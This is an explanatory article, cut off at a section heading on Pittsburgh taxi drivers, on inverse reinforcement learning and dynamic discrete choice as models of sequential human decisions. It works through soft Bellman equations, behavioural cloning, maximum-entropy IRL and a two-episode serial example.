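# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as a model of sequential human decision-making

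## Modelling choices that depend on the future

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that uses a record of someone's successive choices to estimate a policy, which reproduces how the person chooses, and a reward function, which represents their preferences by scoring what they gain from each step. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced the method in 2018 and tested it on simulated robots. Researchers have since used it to model people. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) fitted an extended version to 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform for serialised fiction.

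AIRL rests on an older theory of forward-looking choice, which economists and computer scientists developed separately under the names dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning, respectively. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they have converged on closely related mathematics.

Both use sequential choice data, which record the situations a person was in, the action they took in each, and the situation that followed. A bus company's monthly odometer readings and engine replacements are one example. Another is the movements of East African herders, which Ermon and colleagues (2015) used in *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* to infer which resources the herders valued.

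These records differ from a list of one-off purchases because each action changes what the person can do next. Someone may sit through a slow opening episode to get to the next one. The share of people who choose an option therefore reflects both how much they like it now and what they expect it to lead to. *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024) separates these two influences for fiction. An exciting chapter can keep a reader going because the reader enjoys excitement, and it can also change what the reader expects from later chapters. A raw correlation between excitement and continued reading combines both effects.

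### States, actions and values

The standard way to describe such decisions is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- states $s$, the situations in which the person may have to decide;
- actions $a$, the options open in each state;
- a transition rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the person takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$, the immediate payoff of the action, which economists call flow utility;
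- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the weight the person puts on a payoff one step away (economists usually write $\beta$).

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. If a reader's decision depends on how the last three episodes went, for example, the state has to include that history.

A serial with two episodes illustrates the definitions. At each episode, a reader either reads or leaves. Reading episode 1 leads to episode 2, and every other choice ends the process. Reading episode 1 gives a reward of −0.5 because the reader mildly dislikes it, and reading episode 2 gives +1 because the reader likes it. Leaving always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

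A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of present and future rewards from that state onwards. Occupancy describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\Big].$$

Some writers multiply occupancy by $1-\gamma$ so that the occupancies in an endless process sum to one. Without this factor, a policy's expected total discounted reward is the sum of each occupancy times the matching reward. Occupancy is therefore a convenient way to relate behaviour to reward, and adversarial methods rely on it heavily.

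A perfectly consistent planner solves the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

We can value the serial by working backwards from episode 2, which is worth 1 because reading it is better than leaving. Reading episode 1 is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, which is also better than leaving, so this reader always finishes the serial.

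People in what seems to be the same situation do different things, and a model of a planner who always takes the single best action cannot account for this. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) found such variation in the maintenance records of Harold Zurcher, who ran the workshops of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. If mileage were all that mattered, the best plan would be to replace every engine at one fixed threshold, but Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000.

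The randomness in a person's choices has to be part of the planning problem, so that the person also takes into account that their future choices will be partly random. Rust objected that it is inconsistent to solve the planning problem as before and add an error term to the result, because the analyst then models a person who follows the best plan but analyses the data as if that person randomly departs from it.

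### The soft Bellman equation

With the randomness inside, the equations change only a little. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and planning normally afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The value of the state is no longer the largest $Q$ but a smoothed version of it:

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}.$$

Together these two lines are the soft Bellman equation. The choice probabilities follow the logit rule, which computer scientists know as softmax:

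$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

$\sigma$ is the noise scale. As it approaches zero, the planner always chooses the option with the highest $Q$, as in the ordinary Bellman equation, and as it grows, the choices become uniformly random. Analysts cannot determine $\sigma$ from choices alone, because doubling both $\sigma$ and every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. They usually set it to 1 and measure rewards in units of noise. An option whose $Q$ is 1 higher than another's is then about 2.72 times as likely to be chosen.

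Taking logs of the logit rule gives an identity that much of the later theory uses:

$$\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the state. For a planner of this type, the choice probabilities determine the soft advantages.

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has exactly one solution. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Each pass through the equation multiplies the distance between any two candidate solutions by at most $\gamma$, so repeated passes converge to the solution from any starting guess.

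The serial needs no repeated passes, because it ends. With $\sigma=1$, episode 2 offers a choice between $Q=1$ for reading and $Q=0$ for leaving:

$$V(2)=\log(e^{1}+e^{0})=1.313,\qquad \pi(\text{read}\mid 2)=\frac{e}{e+1}=0.731.$$

The reader at episode 1 looks ahead to that value:

$$Q(1,\text{read})=-0.5+0.9\times 1.313=0.682,$$
$$V(1)=\log(e^{0.682}+e^{0})=1.091,\qquad \pi(\text{read}\mid 1)=0.664.$$

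The complete set of numbers, for readers who all start at episode 1, is as follows.

| State | Action | Reward | $Q$ | Probability | Soft advantage | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | read | −0.5 | 0.682 | 0.664 | −0.409 | 0.664 |
| Episode 1 | leave | 0 | 0 | 0.336 | −1.091 | 0.336 |
| Episode 2 | read | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 | 0.437 |
| Episode 2 | leave | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.313 | 0.161 |

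So the reader reads episode 1 about two-thirds of the time, despite disliking it. A reader with the same tastes who ignored the future would read it only 38 per cent of the time.

### Two explanations of the noise

Computer scientists and economists reach these formulas from different assumptions about where the randomness comes from.

In machine learning, the usual route is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is: $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. With two options it runs from 0, when the choice is certain, to 0.693, when it is a coin toss. The planner receives a bonus of $\sigma H$ at every step on top of the reward. In any one state it therefore looks for the probabilities $q_a$ that maximise

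$$\sum_a q_a\,Q(s,a)+\sigma H(q).$$

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one option to another gains nothing. This requires $Q(s,a)-\sigma\log q_a$ to be the same for every option, so $q_a$ must be proportional to $\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$. This is the logit rule, and substituting it into the objective gives the smoothed maximum. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus lets an analyst treat a person's poorer choices as random mistakes and gives every possible record of choices a positive probability.

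In Rust's account, the person makes no mistakes. They receive $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ and always pick the option with the highest total. The term $\varepsilon(a)$ is a shock to the appeal of option $a$ that the person sees and the analyst does not. For Zurcher, a bad shock to replacing an engine might be that every service bay was full that month, and for a reader it might be a tiring day.

The logit rule then depends on the distribution of the shocks. Rust assumed that they follow the type I extreme-value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, and are independent across options. This family has a helpful property. Take unit-scale shocks, and leave aside the constant that centres them on zero. The probability that every option's total stays below some level $x$ is

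$$\prod_a \exp\{-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))}\}=\exp\Big\{-e^{-x}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big\},$$

which is again a Gumbel distribution, now located at $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The best available total is therefore worth $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ on average, exactly the smoothed maximum, and the probability that a given option comes out on top is the logit probability. Rust also had to assume that, given the observed state, this month's shocks carry no information about next month's. He called this a strong assumption, and his own test found evidence against it for the newer buses.

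The entropy bonus in one theory is the expected unseen payoff in the other. Given that a person chose action $a$, the average shock to that action was $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so less likely actions have larger average shocks when chosen. At episode 2, the average shock is 0.313 when the person reads and 1.313 when they leave, and they end up with 1.313 on average either way. Averaged over both actions, the shock is 0.582, which is also the entropy of a 73–27 choice.

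Kang states as a theorem that a model with unit-scale, mean-zero shocks and a model with an entropy weight of 1 produce the same values, policy and distribution of observed histories if they have the same rewards and discount factor. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two models from choice records, however many they collect.

The mean-zero condition affects choice probabilities in a process that can end, but not in an endless one, where a different mean shifts all values equally. Reading episode 1 gives the reader another decision and another draw of shocks, so a higher mean makes reading more attractive. If the shocks had the standard Gumbel mean of 0.577 instead of zero, the probability of reading episode 1 would rise from 0.664 to 0.769, with no change in the rewards.

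The choice of account also matters for measuring how well off people are. The reader's value at the outset is 1.091, of which 0.105 comes from the rewards (the occupancies times the rewards) and 0.986 from the noise term. On Rust's account, the 0.986 is a real benefit, because the reader picks up the serial on good evenings and skips it on bad ones. If the noise stands for mistakes, it is hard to see why it should count as a benefit. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, though they mention that it could be interpreted as a cost of gathering information about the options. They add that this interpretation has been worked out only for single decisions.

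### From choices back to rewards

So far, the rewards were given and the choices were derived from them. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from records of states, actions and next states. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed it for machine learning as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. Rust had described his bus study in much the same terms thirteen years earlier, as the inverse of the engineer's problem of finding the best maintenance plan. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under new prices or rules, while computer scientists mostly want a reward to train a machine with. In both fields, the choices alone do not determine the reward function, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

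The simplest attempt is to ignore the future. When the discount factor is 0, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note, the model reduces to the static multinomial logit that economists have long used for one-off choices. An analyst who fits that model to the serial reads each reward straight off the odds. At episode 2 this works: $\log(0.731/0.269)=1$, the true reward. Both options end the serial there, so no future benefit is mixed in. At episode 1 the analyst gets

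$$\log(0.664/0.336)=+0.682,$$

and concludes that readers like an episode which they in fact dislike. The true figure is −0.5, and the gap of 1.182 is the discounted value of reaching episode 2.

The static model reproduces both reading rates exactly, so its fit would not reveal the error. The error would show up only when something changed. For example, if the publisher cancelled episode 2 and told everyone, the static model would still predict a reading rate of 66 per cent for episode 1, but the true rate would fall to 38 per cent.

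The same thing happens in real data from Rust's buses. Rust estimated how fast Zurcher believed monthly running costs rose with mileage, once with a discount factor of 0.9999 and once with 0. For the newer buses, the estimated slope was 4.8 with a discount factor of 0.9999 and 109.9 with 0, about 23 times as steep. A manager with a discount factor of 0 ignores the future, so he has no reason to replace an engine until running it for the current month costs more than replacing it. The model can then explain Zurcher's replacements only if old engines are extremely expensive to run.

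The forward-looking and short-sighted versions fitted the records almost equally well. Rust's test favoured the forward-looking one, with a p-value of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older group, and he concluded that the data clearly rejected a short-sighted Zurcher. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) reexamined the raw data, found two types of error in the original analysis, and pointed out that the 0.053 was marginal. The statistical case for a forward-looking Zurcher is therefore weaker than its reputation. Rust also noted that the difference in fit disappears if the cost curve can take any shape.

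The remaining evidence is outside knowledge from Zurcher, who told Rust that maintenance costs rise very slowly as a bus accumulates miles. That agrees with the forward-looking estimate, in which monthly costs rise by about $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, and is hard to reconcile with a slope 23 times as steep.

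## Behavioural cloning: predicting the next choice

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from sequential choice data. The analyst treats each recorded decision as a separate example and fits a model that predicts the action from the state. The model contains no reward, and the analyst need not assume that the person plans. Rawat and Rust liken this to reduced-form econometrics, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. The method goes back to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on autonomous driving. As Bagnell (2015) recounts in *An Invitation to Imitation*, Pomerleau trained a small neural network on camera images paired with a human driver's steering angles.

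Formally, cloning is maximum-likelihood estimation of the policy. With records of $n$ people, the analyst chooses the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i).$$

If there are few states and the policy can take any form, the solution is the observed share of each action in each state. The textbook chapter *Imitation Learning* writes this share as $N(s,a)/\sum_{a'}N(s,a')$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ occurs in state $s$. Suppose 10,000 readers start the two-episode serial, 6,642 read episode 1, and 4,856 of those go on to read episode 2. The shares are 0.664 and 0.731, which match the true probabilities.

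When there are too many states to estimate choice probabilities by counting, the analyst replaces $Q/\sigma$ in the logit rule with a score $f_\theta(s,a)$ for each action. A score that is linear in the attributes of the options gives the ordinary multinomial logit, and a neural network gives a more flexible version. The static logit fitted to the serial earlier was therefore a behavioural clone, and the only mistake was to interpret its scores as rewards. For a noisy planner with $\sigma=1$, differences between scores estimate differences in $Q$, and 0.682 is the correct figure for episode 1.

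Even a perfect clone cannot predict every choice. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the expected loss (the negative log-likelihood per decision) into the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the clone's probabilities are from the true ones, and the entropy of the person's choices. Only the divergence depends on the clone, so the loss cannot fall below the entropy, which is 0.582 at episode 2.

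### How small errors grow

Predicting the next choice from a recorded state is easier than simulating a whole history, because in a simulation each choice affects the next state. Bagnell gives the example of a driving game in which a linear model learns to predict a person's steering from the screen. The model predicts well on held-out data, but when it controls the car, the car soon leaves the road.

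Sooner or later the model steers a little differently from the driver, and the car drifts from the centre of the lane. The screen now shows a view that was rare in the training data, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong. Another error moves the car further out, to views that the driver never produced. The same gap appears in *Imitation Learning*, where a clone based on counts learns a standard exercise, driving a car up a hill, from ten demonstrations. In combinations of position and speed that the demonstrations never reached, the clone picks actions uniformly at random.

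Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the clone's average error rate in the states the demonstrator visits.

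The bound contains the square of $T$ because the first error can happen at any of $T$ steps and, in the worst case, the clone never recovers from it. The chance that the first error happens at a given step is about $\varepsilon$, and it then spoils at most $T$ steps, so summing over all $T$ steps gives at most $T\times T\varepsilon$. For example, a clone that errs with probability 0.001 per step and never recovers loses 4.9 steps out of 100 on average, but 18.8 out of 200. If it recovered immediately, it would lose 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

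No better bound is possible from the error rate alone, because in some problems the loss does grow this fast. Bagnell adds that $T$ should be understood as the length of time over which one mistake can matter, which may be much shorter than the record.

Human choices are noisy, so a clone of a person usually errs by getting a probability slightly wrong, and these errors can also accumulate. For example, if readers of a 50-episode serial continue with probability 0.95 each time, about 7.7 per cent finish. A clone with a probability of 0.96 would produce a completion rate of 13.0 per cent. The data are also sparsest for the late episodes, which few readers reach.

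Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone acts, the demonstrator labels the states it reaches with the correct action, and the analyst retrains the clone on all the data so far. In Bagnell's driving game, ordinary cloning failed three or four times per lap and more data did not fix this, while DAgger brought failures almost to zero with the same number of examples. An analyst with an archive of past choices usually cannot use DAgger, because it would require asking past readers what they would have done at episodes they never opened.

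### When the quadratic growth disappears

The classical bound takes the error rate as given and does not specify how many records a learner needs to achieve it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a learner needs only one trajectory (one complete history) to match the demonstrator perfectly.

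Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore asked how the loss depends on the number of trajectories $n$. They started from the fact that maximising the sum of log-probabilities is also maximum likelihood for whole histories, since the transition probabilities are the same under every candidate policy and drop out. For a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates that includes the true policy, standard theory then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

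$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the distributions of histories that the clone and the person generate. The number of steps $H$ does not appear on the right. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that the clone's shortfall in expected total reward is at most $4R$ times this squared distance, where $R$ is the range of the total reward.

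Their proof counts the histories in which the clone and the demonstrator ever disagree, rather than counting errors at each step. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same along either one's path. The proof therefore needs no extra penalty for the clone's drift into unfamiliar states.

The bound on reward is independent of the horizon only if the candidate policies include the true one and share parameters across steps, so that longer sequences don't add quantities to estimate. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the shortfall grows linearly with $H$, and if each step also has its own parameters, the growth is quadratic again. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow noticeably with the horizon. It did grow when the task was to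 close a string of brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex policy.

The guarantee on reward is weaker when the demonstrator's choices are random, as people's are. The shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. If every step carries a reward, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with $H^2$, unless single choices have little effect on the total reward. But the bound on the distance between histories also holds for random choices, and it matters more to an analyst who wants to simulate what people do.

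The condition most likely to fail with human data is that the true policy is among the candidates. A model of readers violates this condition if it leaves out something they responded to, and Bagnell considers the assumption generally far too strict. Foster and colleagues show that when it fails, the error bound can again include the horizon, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Their result shows that a cloned policy need not fail on long sequences, but it does not guarantee that a misspecified model of human choice will simulate long histories well.

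### Past, future and the missing link between states

Behavioural cloning can account for sequence if the analyst includes history in the state, so its reputation for ignoring sequence is only partly deserved. If the last three episodes affect whether someone continues, a clone that receives them as inputs can learn this. Foster and colleagues note that the same log-likelihood objective is the basis of autoregressive language modelling, in which a model predicts each piece of text from what came before.

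Leaving history out can cause a clone to fail. Bagnell describes a clone that flew a drone through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. It tended to fail by dodging a tree, losing sight of it, and then hitting it sideways while avoiding the next one. Bagnell thought memory was the most promising way to improve it.

A clone also captures the effects of looking ahead, because the estimate of 0.664 already includes them, but it doesn't explain where that number comes from. The cloning objective contains no reward or transition rule, so the probabilities at episodes 1 and 2 are linked only by any parameters they share in the model. For a planner, the soft Bellman equation links them, so if episode 2 changes, choices at episode 1 have to change too.

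Cloning takes little compute because it does without this link. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to solve a planning problem at every gradient step, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

### Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as the same fit

Despite this difference, the two approaches can amount to the same statistical exercise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied entropy-regularised IRL in processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. For each candidate reward $r$, this method calculates how much better a noisy planner could do than the observed people did:

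$$L(r)=J^*(r)-\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_t r(s_t^i,a_t^i).$$

$J^*(r)$ is the largest expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses that any policy can achieve. The method picks the reward that minimizes the gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared this method with maximum likelihood over the policies that a noisy planner would follow under the same candidate rewards.

The comparison rests on the soft advantage identity. Each $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals the value of the current state, minus the reward, minus the expected value of the next state. Along a trajectory the values cancel, apart from a remainder at each transition:

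$$V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

This is the person's luck, or how much better or worse the state they reached was than they could expect. The starting state adds a similar term. Luck averages zero in the population, so the two objectives are equal there up to the factor $\sigma$ and select the same rewards. In a finite sample, they are equal if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the luck in the sample does not cancel exactly, and the two methods can give different estimates. The IRL objective also remains convex in the reward, which makes it easier to minimise, while the likelihood may not.

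A second equivalence holds without any assumption about transitions. Any cloned policy $\pi$ is exactly the policy a noisy planner would follow if the reward were $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Maximum likelihood over a set of policies is therefore equivalent to entropy-regularised IRL over the corresponding log-probability rewards, both in the population and in samples.

For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the squared error in the reward parameters shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. So does the amount by which the KL divergence between the person's histories and the model's exceeds that of the best candidate reward. Earlier results for IRL gave only $1/\sqrt n$. The new rates allow for a misspecified reward and do not require the data to cover every state. For deterministic transitions and a correct model, they also proved that no method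 can improve on the parameter rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their measure of parameter error gives most weight to the directions that affect behaviour most, so the error can be small even when parts of the reward are poorly determined.

Log-likelihood cloning already achieves a $1/n$ rate for the squared Hellinger distance, so IRL does not generally learn to reproduce behaviour faster. But IRL can need fewer records if a simple reward explains a complicated policy.

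### Cancelling the serial half the time

The difference between the methods matters when the rules change. Suppose the publisher starts to cancel the serial after episode 1 half the time, and readers know this when they decide whether to begin. Someone who reads episode 1 now has only an even chance of being offered episode 2:

$$Q(1,\text{read})=-0.5+0.9\times0.5\times1.313=0.091,\qquad \pi(\text{read}\mid1)=0.523.$$

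The clone still predicts 0.664. Its prediction of 0.731 for episode 2 is still correct, because nothing has changed for readers who get that far. But an analyst who uses the clone to simulate the new policy expects 24.3 per cent of readers to finish both episodes, when only 19.1 per cent do. More records from before the change would not help, since they would only make the estimate of 0.664 more precise.

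The clone fails here because readers anticipate the cancellation. If the publisher kept it secret, readers would choose as before and the clone's predictions would be right. The clone could also learn how readers respond if the publisher had announced different cancellation rates in the past, because the analyst could then include the rate in the state. Rawat and Rust make the same point about reduced-form models, which can predict a policy's effects only if the policy has varied enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and varied little, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences to predict what a lower tax would do.

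Adding a reward to the clone does not by itself solve the problem. With the log-probability reward from the second equivalence, reading episode 1 is worth −0.409 and leaving is worth −1.091, while the value of reaching episode 2 is exactly zero. Cancelling episode 2 therefore removes no value, and the planner still reads episode 1 with probability 0.664. This reward and the true one fit the original records equally well, but their predictions for the cancellation differ by 14 percentage points.

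## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The log-probability reward can reproduce any policy because it gives every action in every state its own number. The original form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. The analyst describes each action in each state by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as the length of a road or the genre of an episode, and estimates only the weights $\theta$ from the records.

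A policy's feature totals are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

$$F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ is $\theta^\top F(\pi)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of reward weights and $F(\pi)$ is the policy's expected feature totals. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same expected reward for any weights, so an analyst who does not know someone's weights can still do as well as that person by finding a policy with the same totals. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built a method on this fact in 2004. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies can match the totals, and that the earlier method had no rule for choosing among them.

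If the only feature in the two-episode serial is "reads an episode", whichever episode it is, the observed total is 0.664 + 0.437 = 1.101. A policy matches this total if it always reads episode 1 and then reads episode 2 with probability 0.11, or if it reads episode 1 with probability 0.58 and then always reads episode 2. For any probability of reading episode 1 between 0.58 and 1, some probability of reading episode 2 also gives a match.

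Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed taking the matching policy with the greatest causal entropy, which is the discounted sum of the entropies of the person's choices:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes nothing about behaviour beyond what the observed feature totals require. Among the policies that match those totals, the one with the greatest causal entropy provably minimises the analyst's worst-case expected log loss. In the worst case, an opponent may choose any behaviour with the observed totals, and the analyst must assign probabilities to each choice before seeing it. This guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities are known. It concerns prediction, so it does not show that the weights are someone's preferences.

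In the one-feature serial, the rule selects a policy under which 73 per cent of readers read episode 1 and 56 per cent of those go on to read episode 2. The true shares are 66 and 73 per cent. The selected policy has a causal entropy of 1.033, against 0.986 for the true one, and a single weight of 0.25 for reading either episode. It matches the total number of episodes read exactly, but it does not show that readers dislike the first episode and like the second, because feature matching reproduces behaviour only in as much detail as the features describe.

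### Why the answer is a logit policy

The constrained problem turns into a familiar one once the analyst attaches a penalty weight to each feature total. With $\hat F$ for the observed totals, the objective becomes

$$H(\pi)+\theta^\top\big(F(\pi)-\hat F\big).$$

For fixed $\theta$, the term $\theta^\top\hat F$ is constant. The rest is the expected discounted sum of the rewards $\theta^\top\phi$ plus an entropy bonus at every step. This is the noisy planner's objective with $\sigma=1$, so the best policy is the logit policy from the soft Bellman equation, and the penalty weights act as reward weights.

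It remains to choose $\theta$. If everyone starts in state $s_0$, the objective at its best policy is

$$g(\theta)=V_\theta(s_0)-\theta^\top\hat F,$$

and the analyst minimises it. For each policy, the objective is a straight-line function of $\theta$, and $g$ takes the largest of these at every point, so $g$ is convex and has no false minima. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\nabla V_\theta(s')\Big].$$

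This recursion adds up discounted features in the same way that the ordinary value of a policy adds up discounted rewards. Hence $\nabla V_\theta(s_0)=F(\pi_\theta)$, and the direction that reduces $g$ fastest is

$$\hat F-F(\pi_\theta),$$

the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. If people collect more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

In the population, the same weights also maximise a likelihood, because the values cancel along each history as they did in the comparison with cloning. With discounting, the values cancel only if the choice at step $t$ counts with weight $\gamma^t$. Gleave and Toyer call the result a discounted likelihood. It is the ordinary likelihood when $\gamma=1$, but otherwise it gives later choices less influence. Economists usually count every choice equally, which would change the estimated weight in the one-feature serial from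 0.25 to 0.27. If a model can match every choice probability exactly, the same choice probabilities maximise both likelihoods.

### One step on the serial

The algorithm repeats three operations until the totals match.

1. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, starting from the last step if the process ends, and produces choice probabilities.
2. The forward pass starts from the observed starting states and uses those probabilities and the transition rule to calculate how often the model visits each state and takes each action. This gives the predicted feature totals.
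3. The update moves the weights by a small multiple of the observed totals minus the predicted ones.

Suppose the serial now has two features, one for reading each episode, and both weights start at zero. In the backward pass, reading and leaving are equally good at episode 2, so the episode's value is $\log 2=0.693$ and the predicted probability of reading it is 0.5. At episode 1, reading has a value of $0.9\times0.693=0.624$, which gives a probability of 0.651. The forward pass converts these probabilities into discounted counts of 0.651 for episode 1 and $0.9\times0.651\times0.5=0.293$ for episode 2. Subtracting these from the observed counts of 0.664 and 0.437 gives a gradient of 0.013 for episode 1 and 0.144 for episode 2. The table shows what happens if the analyst adds the whole gradient to the weights.

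| | Weights | Reading probabilities | Predicted counts | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0.651, 0.500 | 0.651, 0.293 | 0.013, 0.144 |
| After one step | 0.013, 0.144 | 0.669, 0.536 | 0.669, 0.323 | −0.005, 0.114 |
| Solution | −0.5, 1 | 0.664, 0.731 | 0.664, 0.437 | 0, 0 |

The first step raises the weights on both episodes, although readers dislike episode 1. The next backward pass carries the increase for episode 2 back to episode 1. The model now predicts slightly too much reading there, so the weight on episode 1 starts to fall. Several dozen steps of this size bring the weights close to −0.5 and 1. The static logit gave episode 1 a reward of +0.682 from the same records because it had no backward pass.

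With these weights, the analyst can solve the planning problem again for a publisher who cancels the serial half the time. The predicted reading rate for episode 1 is 0.523, which is correct. The correct prediction depends on the choice of features. Neither feature applies to leaving, so the reward for leaving is fixed at zero. If leaving had its own feature at each episode, infinitely many sets of weights would match the records, including the log-probability reward that failed the same test.

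### Paths and random transitions

The version from 2008 assigned probabilities to whole paths. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big\{\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big\},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. Paths with equal total reward are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues contrasted this with models in which the driver compares only the best route available after each turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. A driver who compares only the best remaining routes is indifferent at the first junction, so the lone route gets half the traffic and the other two get a quarter each. In the maximum-entropy model each route gets a third, because a branch with two good routes has a higher soft value than a branch with one.

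For deterministic transitions without discounting, the path version and the causal version give the same policy. When transitions are random, the path version multiplies each path's probability by the probabilities of its transitions and then rescales. The value of an action becomes

$$r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$$

in place of $r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. The first expression is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the possible next states differ in value. In effect, the model lets a person make a lucky outcome more likely because it is rewarding, which nobody can do. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the transitions, whereas causal entropy counts only the randomness of the person's choices, given what they know at the time.

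For the serial that the publisher cancels half the time, the path version with the same discount applied to the value of episode 2 predicts a reading rate of 0.564 for episode 1. The true rate is 0.523. An analyst who fitted this version to records from that serial would estimate the reward for episode 1 as −0.665 instead of −0.5. The model overestimates what readers expect to gain from continuing, so the estimated reward for episode 1 has to be lower to match the proportion of readers who leave.

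The error can be much larger when bad outcomes are severe. Gleave and Toyer describe a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to a goal worth 1 or a disaster worth −100, so its average worth is −49.5. Without discounting, the path version gives it a value of about 0.31, the goal's reward minus $\log 2$. Ziebart and colleagues presented their 2008 treatment as an approximation for cases in which randomness has little effect on behaviour. The causal version does not need that assumption.

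### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

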